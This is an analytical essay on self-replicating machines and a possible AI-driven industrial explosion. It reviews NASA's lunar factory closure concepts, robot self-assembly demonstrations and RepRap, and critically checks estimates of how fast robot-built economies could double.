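Frosch's estimate of "a decade or so" was half as long as the timeline NASA's own team produced a year later. Nobody funded the programme, so the absence of a lunar factory in 1990 does not show how long it would have taken. The first demonstration is a fairer test of the team's optimism, because it needed no rocket or new chemistry and was supposed to cost at most 50 million dollars. Yet when researchers at Johns Hopkins University achieved part of it 22 years later, they used small Lego-based robots made from only four complex parts each. Companies might not have wanted to pay for a robot that copied itself from a kit, but they had good reason to want an arm that could assemble 500 parts reliably, and they were still hiring people for that sort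 of work.

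## How much of itself can a machine system make?

The Lego-based robots at Johns Hopkins could build copies of themselves from only four parts because people had already made those parts, one of which was a complete controller. Closure measures how much of the work of making parts the machines do themselves.

### Matter, energy and information

NASA's 1980 team divided closure into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can make every part of a copy from the materials around it. It has energy closure if it can supply enough power in a usable form, so a solar-powered factory has to be able to make solar panels. It has information closure if it can direct all the work itself, so a factory that made all its own parts under teleoperation would lack it.

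Under the laws of thermodynamics, even a system with complete closure could not reproduce without taking in soil and sunlight, but nobody outside the system has to prepare these inputs.

The team measured partial closure with the Tukey ratio, the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of everything needed for a copy. It is zero for a fully closed system. The ratio is easy to calculate but can mislead. A factory that needs 100 tons of inputs for a copy and imports 50 kilograms of chips has a ratio of only 0.05%, yet it can't make a working copy without the chips.

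The team also asked whether a system could make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A workshop with a lathe, for example, can make shafts but may have steel for only 150 of the 200 that a copy needs. Even with enough steel, it will never finish a copy if the shafts take three years and the lathe wears out in two.

Printing speed can greatly affect how long a machine system takes to reproduce itself. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting a lunar industry with 7.7 tons of machines, including eight 3D printers that each make half a kilogram of parts an hour. Running 70% of the time, the printers would take about 114 days to make 7.7 tons of parts. But the slower commercial printers of the time made only 0.1 kilograms an hour, and would take 19 months. The first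 machines made on the Moon would also be about 2.5 times as heavy as the originals, because the local alloys would be poor. With the slower printers, the first generation would take almost four years to produce the second.

### Why the list of parts can end

A gear-cutting machine also needs bearings, a motor and a frame. Other machines have to make these, and those machines contain still more parts. NASA's team found that for the list of parts to end, each part must add fewer than one new part on average.

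Suppose the original system has $N$ kinds of part, and making each kind requires machines that add $m$ kinds not already on the list. The $N$ kinds add $Nm$ new ones, these add $Nm^2$ more, and so on:

$$N + Nm + Nm^2 + \dots = \frac{N}{1-m} \qquad \text{if } m < 1$$

NASA's lunar factory might have had about 1,000 kinds of part. If each kind added an average of $m$ new kinds, the full list would have 2,000 kinds when $m$ was 0.5, 10,000 when it was 0.9, and 100,000 when it was 0.99. If $m$ stayed at 1 or more, the list would never end. A small error in $m$ therefore hardly matters when $m$ is low, but it can determine whether the factory is possible when $m$ is close to 1.

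The list probably does end. One lathe can make thousands of kinds of shaft, and most machines use the same few types of bolt. As the list grows, more of what each new machine needs is already on it, so $m$ falls. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued that all existing machines together contain a finite number of kinds of part, and that a finite number of operations can make them.

But this only shows that *some* finite set of machines is enough, and that set could be most of the world's industry. The NASA team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

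For chemicals, the team did work through the list. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, starts with the 12 elements needed for structures, electronics and magnets. It then adds whatever is needed to extract and purify them, checks how to make the additions, and repeats this until nothing new appears. This increased the number of elements from 12 to 18, as if $m$ were one third. The final list also includes 12 minerals or mineral types and 11 process chemicals.

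*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, estimates that a full parts list would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, so it assumes instead that a typical part weighs 100 grams. That gives about a million parts for a 100-ton factory. For the factory to copy itself in a year, a casting robot would have to prepare a mould every 30 seconds. The team thought that four processes could make most parts: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, extruding fibres and cutting with lasers.

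The argument is plausible for the appendix's examples, such as bolts, shafts, springs and hoses, but these do not include gears, ball bearings or sensors. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre on small parts, while makers of robot gearboxes work to micrometres. The lasers would have to supply the extra precision, and the appendix does not show that they could do so for a gear or a bearing at 30 seconds a part.

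### How much soil a kilogram of machine takes

A factory also needs enough of each element. NASA measured this with the extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil that the factory has to process to get the amount of an element that goes into one kilogram of machine:

$$R = \frac{O}{E \times I}$$

$O$ is the element's share of the machine, $I$ is its share of the soil, and $E$ is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 93% for every element. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical machine, using NASA's data for soil from the Moon's dark plains.

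| Element | Share of machine | Share of soil | Soil per kilogram of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 50% | 13.2% | 4.1 kg |
| Aluminium | 49% | 6.8% | 7.7 kg |
| Copper | 1% | 0.00144% | 747 kg |

The factory can take all three elements from the same soil, so it needs 747 kilograms rather than the sum of the three figures. Processing only 8 kilograms would supply all the iron and aluminium it needs but only about 1% of the copper. Its closure by mass would already be 99%, but the robots would have almost no copper for their motors. Reaching 100% takes 93 times as much soil.

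NASA's team made the same calculation for three more realistic mixtures. One matched the materials the United States consumed from 1972 to 1976. Another was "demandite", an average of the non-fuel minerals people use. The third was the team's estimate for its lunar factory. The last column gives the soil needed to make 100 tons of machinery a year.

| Mixture | Elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure | Soil per year |
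|---|---|---|---|
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tons |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tons |
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tons |

All three pass 90% closure at 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The team estimated that the remainder would take 10 to 1,000 times as much.

The lunar factory needs much less soil because its designers left out scarce elements, including copper. Its wires would be aluminium, insulated with threads of spun basalt. Aluminium wire has to be thicker to carry the same current, but that is a small drawback compared with needing hundreds of kilograms more soil. Other substitutions would have larger drawbacks. Many compact robot motors use neodymium magnets, and a machine that was 1% neodymium would need 281 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of its mass. Motors without these magnets exist, but they are usually heavier for the same torque.

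Hydrogen had the smallest margin between supply and need. According to estimates in the appendix on chemical processing, if the factory processed 40 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine, it could extract at most 200 kilograms of hydrogen a year, and its water, acids and other chemicals would use 95% of this. The factory could therefore lose only 10 kilograms a year, and a serious leak might stop it from reproducing. The team suggested importing a little hydrogen if necessary.

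Extraction ratios matter much less on Earth, where geological processes have already concentrated many elements into ores. The invented machine's copper would take about 2 kilograms of 0.5% copper ore per kilogram of machine, instead of 747 kilograms of soil. But the ores are in different places, so a system that used them would need mines and transport across a continent or more.

Laboratory work on extraction has made some progress. *Building out a self-sufficient industrial ecology from aluminium production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports turning simulated lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing. This is a small part of NASA's phase D, in which machines start from raw minerals. People still ran the process, and the wire is only one of the materials a factory would need.

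### What to import

The last few percent of a system are the hardest for it to make, so a designer can import them as "vitamin parts." Early studies of manufacturing in space found that 90% to 96% of the mass could come from lunar material. The other 4% to 10% might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

According to Freitas and Merkle, Gerard O'Neill argued in 1990 against trying to have machines make all of their own parts. He wanted them to copy only the heavy, repetitive parts, because many of the complex components are light and therefore cheap to launch.

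Importing parts also shortens the list of parts the system must make, because it no longer needs the machines that make the imported ones. With 1,000 original kinds of part and $m$ at 0.99, the full list has 100,000 kinds. If the system imported one in ten of the new kinds, $m$ would fall to 0.891 and it would have to make only about 9,200 kinds. Importing the parts that need the most new machinery would shorten the list further.

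Today those would be much the same parts as in 1980:

- Chips are the clearest case. NASA's appendix on parts put the lunar factory's electronics plant at 7 tons, but a single lithography machine of the most advanced kind, which prints the patterns on chips, now weighs about 150 tons or more. Metzger and colleagues reasonably point out that a lunar industry could use cruder chips. Those would be good enough to control a motor, but probably not to run a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters. Learned control has made general-purpose robots more plausible, but it has also made them more dependent on the parts that are hardest to make.
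- Precision bearings and gears contain only ordinary steel, but need grinding and measuring machines accurate to micrometres or better. Those machines have precision bearings too.
- Sensors such as cameras and joint encoders combine chips with fine optics or magnets. They weigh little, and a robot needs dozens of them.

Importing electronics becomes less practical as the system grows. Electronics make up about 5% of the mass of Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines, and 15 kilograms of each 150-kilogram robot. In their faster scenario, the industry ends up with as many as 100,000 robots. If all the electronics came from Earth, those robots alone would need 1,500 tons of them, more than 35 times the 41 tons that the plan would launch in total. Making 99% of the electronics on the Moon would cut the imports to 15 tons. But if the industry kept growing and still imported the other 1%,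 the imports would be back to 1,500 tons before the number of robots had doubled seven times.

They therefore plan to replace the imports in stages. The industry would first import complete machines, then boxes of electronics, then only chips. Robots would build lithography machines around imported chips, and later generations would make 90%, 95%, 99% and finally 100% of their own electronics. The authors do not show in detail how robots would build the lithography machines, but they expect the work to become as easy for robots as it is for people after another couple of decades of improvement in dexterity and vision.

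O'Neill disagrees with Metzger's group less than it seems, because they are considering industries of different sizes. O'Neill wanted to start with less than 50 tons of equipment and stop after seven doublings, at about 6,400 tons. If 5% of that were electronics, he would have had to launch 320 tons, which a large space programme could manage. An industry that keeps doubling for decades can't depend on rockets for its electronics. On Earth, it could buy its vitamin parts, the ones it can't make itself, but its purchases could grow only as fast as its suppliers could expand.

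People can also be a "vitamin", something the system needs but cannot make. O'Neill's institute concluded around 1980 that people on Earth could control many of the machines by radio, but that the repairman was "the indispensable person in space". Unlike predictable routine work, a repair starts with working out what has gone wrong, which is still a good reason to expect information closure to come late.

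### Robots made from ready-made units

*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes von Neumann's warning that by choosing parts that are too large, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". The most informative thing about a robot that copies itself is therefore what people gave it to start with.

*An autonomous self-replicating robotic system* (Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian, 2003) describes the Johns Hopkins robot. Its four units were a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. People placed the units at known spots on a 2-by-3-metre surface, with painted lines between them. The robot followed the lines, picked up three of the units one at a time and pushed them onto the fourth. Magnets and shaped blocks helped align them.

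Each copy took 135 seconds, and the robot made slight errors in only a few of more than 20 trials, according to Freitas and Merkle. The copies could make copies too, so the robot passed NASA's fertility test. The published procedure has no step for copying the program, though NASA's version required one. The new robot switches itself on 20 seconds after it is finished, so its controller must have arrived already programmed.

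Suthakorn and Chirikjian also worked on this gap. They had students build machines that copied simple control circuits by inspecting them, without a separate description. The circuits were far simpler than a robot's controller, but the work addressed information closure, which most demonstrations leave out.

Zykov, Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built their 2005 robot from identical cubes about the size of a fist. Each cube already contained a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, according to Weiss in Science News, and its two halves could swivel against each other. A stack of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes and built a second stack, which helped to complete itself. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that this took two and a half minutes. People put the new cubes at feeding stations, and the table supplied the power. Lipson told The Engineer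 that self-replication is a continuum, not a yes-or-no property. That seems right, but this robot is near the easy end because it only had to assemble ready-made cubes.

Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, published a new experiment, *Robotic Budding*, in October 2026 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The robots are built from identical modules, each with two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and ten magnets. A robot of three or five modules crawls up to loose modules and attaches them magnetically. The new modules then fold into a second robot of the same shape, and the two robots pull apart. The parent keeps all its original modules.

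The loose modules did not need guide lines or feeding stations, which is an advance on the earlier robots. But the 2026 robot could work in a less orderly workspace only because a person watched it and steered it with three commands: forward, left and right. The 2003 robot directed itself, though it needed an orderly workspace. Zhang and colleagues report one success with each shape and have not yet tested whether the copies can reproduce.

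These robots cannot make their own modules. Freitas and Merkle describe a proposal by the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel for working toward that goal. After each success, researchers would double the number of parts in the robot and halve the complexity of each part. Seven rounds would take a four-part robot to 512 parts, about as many as in the PUMA arm that NASA had in mind. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) moved toward this with a robot that assembled a copy of itself from six simpler units. The 2026 robots have three or five units, each of which is itself a small robot. Researchers have made progress on shape and on messier surroundings, but very little on reducing the complexity of the parts people supply.

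### A printer that printed its own parts

Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in England. RepRap is a 3D printer that builds objects from melted plastic, including many of its own parts. Sells's *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* describes how the printer made a set of these parts, which people assembled into a working copy. The copy then made one of its own parts. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* reports that a team member in New Zealand assembled the copy.

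According to RepRap's website, the machine makes 70% of itself, but such figures depend on what people count. Sells left fasteners out of his count. If a printer had 200 screws, nuts and washers and 100 other parts, 70 of them printed, it would make 70% of its parts with fasteners excluded and 23% with them included. RepRap's developers planned for later versions to print their own circuits, though not their chips.

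*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) estimates that people built about 4,500 RepRap printers in two and a half years. If they had all descended from a single printer, the population would have doubled about every two and a half months. That rate partly reflects how many people wanted a cheap printer and were willing to assemble one. Some of the early machines also used parts that people had cut from acrylic sheet rather than printed.

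Although RepRap printers could reproduce themselves, their population did not keep growing that way. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that only a tiny fraction of owners ever print another printer, because mass-produced models based on the design cost less. A factory can mould a plastic part in seconds, while a printer may need an hour. A factory full of general-purpose robots could face the same competition from cheaper, specialised machines.

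### Robots in robot factories

News reports about "robots building robots" can describe very different amounts of work. The best described recent example is UBTech's factory for humanoid robots in Liuzhou. Two of the company's own models, Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, unpack, stack, load and carry components there, according to *Ерата на машините* on the Bulgarian news site Vesti. Robot arms and other automatic machines help with the assembly, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of tests. At a rate of one robot every ten minutes, the plant would need room to test at least 24 at a time.

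*Роботы делают роботов* (2026), from the Latvian news site Mixnews, reports that people still work alongside the machines and that UBTech has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do. If carrying and loading made up a fifth of the labour and the humanoids did all of it, the plant would still need people or other machines for the rest. The humanoids help make more humanoids, but the plant does not make the arms and vehicles that do much of the other work, so it could not build a second plant. It also depends on outside suppliers for parts.

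The table places these systems on NASA's scale, where phase A is assembly from finished parts and phase C adds making the parts.

| System | What people supply | What people still do | NASA phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins robot, 2003 | Four finished units | Set out the units and guide lines | Most of A, with very few parts |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Finished cubes and power | Feed in the cubes | Part of A |
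| Johns Hopkins robot, 2007 | Six simpler units | Prepare the workspace | Part of A |
| RepRap | Plastic, motors, screws and electronics | All the assembly | Part of C, without A |
| Columbia modules, 2026 | Finished modules | Steer the robot | Part of A |
| UBTech's plant, 2026 | Components and production machinery | An undisclosed share of the work | Not yet A |

The modular robots can only assemble parts and RepRap can only make them, so a useful next test would combine the two. Robot arms would assemble a printer from plastic parts made by another printer, along with bought motors, chips and screws, and the new printer would then make the plastic parts for a third. Even with all the hardest components bought, this would be difficult. If assembly took 300 steps and the arms had a 99.9% chance of success at each, they would finish a printer without a mistake about 74% of the time.

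## How fast would output grow if robots built robots?

People still supply most of the parts and much of the labour for every robot that helps to make other robots. If machines could replace human labour, including the labour of making machines, a robot factory's output could go into building more factories, and a shortage of workers would not slow this down. Researchers call the resulting rapid, compounding growth in physical production an industrial explosion.

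### Four premises

The argument for an industrial explosion has four premises:

1. AI can direct machines as well as people do, in every job that production needs.
2. The machines, including the computers that run the AI, are cheap to make compared with the work they do.
3. Together, the machines can make all their own inputs, from steel and electricity to gearboxes and chips.
4. Their owners reinvest much of the output in more machines.

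Exponential growth follows from these. Let $K$ be the value of all the machines and buildings, and $a$ the value of the goods that each dollar of them makes in a year, after paying for materials. The owners reinvest a share $s$ of these goods, and a share $d$ of the machines and buildings wears out each year. The stock then grows at the rate:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = (s\,a - d)\,K$$

A larger stock makes proportionally more, so it keeps growing by the same percentage and doubles in a fixed time:

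$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{s\,a - d} \approx \frac{0.69}{s\,a - d}$$

Output per dollar, $a$, stays constant only if AI can direct every new machine and the system makes its own inputs. If each machine needed a worker, or a gearbox from a supplier that could not expand, some machines would stand idle. Then $a$ would fall as $K$ rose, and growth would slow to the rate at which the supply of the scarce input grew. Halving the cost of machines that do the same work doubles $a$.

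This table gives doubling times for an invented economy in which each dollar of machines and buildings makes 80 cents of goods a year:

| Share of output reinvested | 5% wears out each year | 10% wears out | 20% wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 years | 1.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 6.3 years | 11.6 years | The stock shrinks |

Wear makes little difference when owners reinvest everything, but it can stop growth when they reinvest only a fifth. Today's economy is closer to the bottom row. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. He thinks investment is low because there would be no one to staff extra factories, and that it would rise sharply if robots could do the work.

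### AI-directed workers, then robots

Growth could speed up before capable robots exist. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for Forethought, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People doing manual jobs wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them, advises each one in real time and coordinates whole factories. This stage could come before capable robots because the AI needs only cognitive ability.

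By one estimate, AI direction of workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best would double output, running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together these gains multiply output by 12, which the estimate rounds down to ten.

Multiplying these factors probably counts some of the gain twice, since the top firms do well partly because they have good workers. The extra manual workers would also need tools and floor space, unless they took night shifts on the existing machines. In any case, this gain happens only once and ends when every worker is as productive as a person can be.

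In the second stage, robots and other machines gradually take over all the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a self-reproducing system of machines like NASA's, spread over many factories, and do not expect any single robot to copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from tiny components. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, as bacteria do, but nobody knows how to build ones that could make a wide range of products.

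### Two ways to estimate a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the robots would multiply at first in two ways. One starts from the question of how long a factory takes to produce goods worth as much as the factory itself. US manufacturers in 2022 had capital of 5.4 and value added of 2.6, where value added means sales minus purchases from other firms:

$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

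The note gives both figures in billions of dollars, but they should be in trillions. Manufacturing value added was about 2.65 trillion dollars in 2022, according to official statistics in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2024). The capital of the separate manufacturing industries in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* adds up to about 5.46 trillion dollars. Both figures in the note are off by the same factor, so their ratio is still right.

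Dividing capital by output gives the doubling time if no new machine starts work until there are enough to double the stock. If each machine started work as soon as it was built, compounding would cut the time to 1.4 years. The calculation also leaves out wear. If 8% of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would go back up to 1.7 years, still somewhat shorter than 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the figures leave out labour, which is very roughly half the total cost. They expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for the labour, and AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Most of the reduction therefore comes from AI management. They estimate this speedup by scaling down the gains they expect in the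 first stage, and nobody has yet observed it in a factory.

The other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in:

$$\frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000} \times 12 = 5 \text{ months}$$

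But the $100,000 only covers renting a share of the factory for the time it takes to make one robot. If the number of robots doubled every few months, somebody would have to keep building new factories, and each would have to earn back its cost within one doubling instead of over ten years or so. Suppose a fifth of the robot's price pays for a factory that the maker normally writes off over ten years. With a doubling time of $T$ years, that fifth becomes $10/T$ times as expensive, and the robot breaks even when:

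$$240{,}000\,T = 80{,}000 + 20{,}000 \times \frac{10}{T}$$

This gives a $T$ of about 1.1 years, so factory costs alone raise it from five months to 13. If the whole price were factory costs, $T$ would be two years. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that building factories in weeks would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. They estimate one to two years, then lower this back to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

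They are right to trust this estimate less than the first. The wage measures what an hour of labour is worth while workers are scarce, and it would fall as robots multiplied. A robot also needs tools, buildings and electricity to do $240,000 of work, and its price does not include them. Their overall result is not very precise either. The main text says the doubling time might be on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades".

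### Would the doublings get faster?

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten as robots become cheaper to make. They rely on learning curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry gains experience. If a robot takes half as much work to build, they reason, the robots will multiply twice as fast. They collected these estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve:

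| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve costs |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, from an investment firm that gives no raw data | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |

From these they estimate that the growth rate would itself double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. The consequences are dramatic. Suppose costs halve after every three doublings and the first three take a year each. The next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on:

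$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 6 \text{ years}$$

In theory, the number of robots becomes infinite after six years. If each halving of costs takes one doubling, this happens after two years, and if it takes five doublings, after ten. A physical limit would stop the growth first, and Davidson and Hadshar think that limit would be energy. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, there could be about 100 trillion of them, or over 10,000 for every person. That is a billion times the number of humanoids that had been built when the note appeared, so reaching it would take about 30 doublings.

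By then, the same learning curves would have cut the doubling time from a year to a few days in their slow case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fast case. No factory can copy itself in a second, so at least the fast estimate is meaningless, which casts doubt on extending the curves so far. The data come from industries that took decades to complete a few doublings, which gave them time to do research and their suppliers time to improve. Costs may not fall as much per doubling if the doublings take weeks. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that if some necessary machine or building did not become cheaper, it could hold back everything else.

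They use animals to check how fast machines might reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and since flies have brains and sense their surroundings, machines with some intelligence might reproduce as fast. They also consider rats, because flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy. In a later Forethought podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson discusses the case for doubling every week.

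The comparison with fruit flies shows that physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly, but it leaves out closure, the extent to which a system makes its own inputs. A fruit fly population doubles in days when it has plenty of fruit, but it would grow much more slowly if the flies had to produce the fruit from soil and air. A factory could also copy itself quickly if it received finished motors and chips.

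### Counting what every industry buys

One of the two one-year estimates covers only manufacturers and the other only a single robot, but robot factories also need mines, power stations and roads. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, accounted for these with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. His August 2026 article summarises a longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

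An invented economy with only two industries shows how such a table works. One makes metal and the other makes machinery, and both need machinery to operate. All figures are in millions of dollars:

| | Metal industry | Machinery industry |
|---|---|---|
| Output in a year | 50 | 100 |
| Metal used up in a year | 10 | 40 |
| Machinery installed | 75 | 50 |
| Machinery worn out in a year | 7.5 | 5 |

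The two industries use all 50 of the metal. They have 125 of machinery installed and make 100 a year, of which 12.5 replaces machinery that has worn out. The other 87.5 is new capacity, so the economy can grow at a rate of 87.5 ÷ 125 = 70% a year and double in about a year.

That growth rate depends on the size of the metal industry relative to the machinery makers, and the original mix gives the fastest growth. If the metal industry were large enough to make 80 instead of 50, the economy would have 170 of machinery installed but would still make only 100 of machinery a year. Some of the metal would go unused, and growth would be 49%. If the metal industry could make only 40, the machinery makers would run short of metal and produce 80, and growth would be 63%.

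### Von Neumann's fastest mix

John von Neumann, who described the self-copying machine with a tape, had already found a general way to calculate the best mix. He presented it at Princeton in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). He modeled an economy as a list of processes, each of which turns some goods into others in one unit of time. Process $i$ uses up $a_{ij}$ of good $j$ and produces $b_{ij}$ of it. The model accounts for wear by treating used and new machines as different goods.

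If the economy runs each process at an intensity $x_i$, it can grow by a factor $\alpha$ in each period only if it makes enough of every good for the next, larger round:

$$\alpha \sum_i a_{ij}\,x_i \le \sum_i b_{ij}\,x_i \qquad \text{for every good } j$$

For any mix, the good with the lowest ratio of output to input limits growth. The fastest-growing mix makes this lowest ratio, $\alpha$, as high as possible. Von Neumann proved that such a mix always exists and that no other can sustain faster growth. The method does not assume that the economy can grow. If the highest $\alpha$ the data allow is less than 1, the economy shrinks whatever the mix.

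His assumptions fit a robot economy better than a human one. He assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output, that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and that people consume only what they need to work and reinvest the rest. Human workers cannot multiply every year, but factories could make more robots, whose "necessities of life" are electricity and spare parts.

### Binder's result

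Binder applied this method to the US tables for 2017, the latest detailed set. The article counts 402 industries, and the technical version uses the 398 for which the figures for goods and producers match. He combined them with official data on each industry's machines and buildings and how fast they wear out, and added the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on. If $A$ holds the materials each industry uses, $D$ the replacement of worn-out equipment and $B$ the equipment it needs, the fastest growth rate $g$ is the highest one that satisfies:

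$$x = A\,x + D\,x + g\,B\,x$$

where $x$ lists the output of every industry. This is the two-industry calculation with 398 rows.

He then added an industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. In the central case, a robot costs $30,000, works nearly all the time and replaces about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The estimate he used for the computing power needed to match a human brain is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. At the central value, a server replaces about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

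This table starts with free labour and adds one cost at a time. Round-the-clock operation includes stops for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency.

| Costs included | Doubling time, plants on today's hours | Doubling time, plants running round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings, with free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
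| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

This is the basis for Binder's main result that output could double roughly every year, or in under two years with construction delays. He also says an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out the delays and the more expensive resources, because halving the growth rate in the row that includes them gives a doubling time of about 28 months.

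In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from about 5% of output today to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robots would make up only 1.4%. A robot can pay for itself in six weeks, but the whole economy takes a year to double because most of the effort goes into the buildings, machine tools and metal that the robots need.

Robot costs matter more than Binder's article suggests. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect the growth rate significantly. In the technical series, with plants running round the clock, making robots ten times as expensive and computing requirements ten times as large raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. That is still fast, but it cuts the growth rate by more than 40%.

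### Waiting for buildings

A half-built factory makes nothing, and in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year construction project misses two doublings. In its third part, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple formula. If each dollar of capital makes $a$ dollars of new capital a year, and the new capital takes $\tau$ years to start working, then, leaving out wear, the growth rate is the $g$ that satisfies:

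$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With $a$ at 0.8 and no delay, output doubles in 10 months. A six-month delay raises this to 14 months, and a two-year delay raises it to 22. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders order some materials near the end. Binder thinks robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months, so he expects an effective delay of two or three months for buildings, though the table above uses six.

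The same formula weakens the case for doubling in days. Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of robots doubles the growth rate, but with a six-month delay, raising $a$ from 0.8 to 1.6 increases growth by only 65%. For output to double every week with the same delay, each dollar of capital would have to produce more than two billion dollars of new capital a year. Doubling in days would therefore require machines that can build factories and power stations in days, as well as cheaper robots.

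Moderately faster growth seems more attainable. Binder estimates that the doubling time could fall to between four and eight months if companies chose the existing or past production methods best suited to cheap robot labour and rapid growth. They would need no offices, and they could build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since a machine that lasts 30 years does most of its work after the economy has grown so much that the machine's output hardly matters. They could also return to some older methods, since a steel mill in 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton. The highest growth rate calculated from the US tables has more than halved since 1947.

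Binder acknowledges that some of these gains are uncertain. He also allows for a far smaller gain from better management than the threefold gain Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run firms. A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he assumes AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants.

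### Starting from today's economy

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no country does. In the two-industry example, suppose the economy again has 125 units of machinery, but only 20 of them are in the machinery industry. That industry can make only 40 units a year. After replacing 12.5 worn-out units, the economy's stock of machinery grows by 22% instead of 70%, even though it has plenty of metal.

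The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition with 71 industries. An imaginary planner starts with the US economy, keeps consumption at today's level and invests the rest of output to grow the economy as fast as possible. Binder tracks energy production because everything needs energy and power plants require a lot of capital.

| Energy production reaches | Plants on today's hours | Plants running round the clock |
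|---|---|---|
| Twice today's level | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times exclude construction delays. With round-the-clock operation, a six-month construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. The modelled robot stock reaches about 20 million after four years. Binder considers this broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's estimates of how fast people could expand robot production. However, he models the robot industry as a blend of existing industries such as machinery and cars, so the model cannot show a shortage of particular gears.

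The planner is the least realistic part of the model. Real investors would not know in advance which industries to expand, and some would wait to see whether the robots worked. However, in a simpler model, a slow start delays the doubling of output by only about seven years. If investors put 13% of national output into an automated sector every year, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve, because the sector starts 130 times smaller and needs about seven doublings, at about one a year, to catch up.

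Consumers could slow the growth more permanently. In economists' usual models of saving, people would consume roughly half of what such an economy could reinvest, but Binder doubts that these models apply and expects competition to keep investment high. If two countries started equal and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the production after two years. That gives rivals a good reason to invest, but they could still agree to grow more slowly, and voters could still demand a larger share.

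### How independent are the estimates?

Three calculations give a doubling time of about a year, but they are not all independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with the idea of comparing capital with output, and Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's series. Davidson and Hadshar's calculation and Binder's both use official US data on the value of machines and buildings. Binder's is much more thorough, because it includes the suppliers and finds the best mix of industries, but an error in how statisticians value old equipment would affect both.

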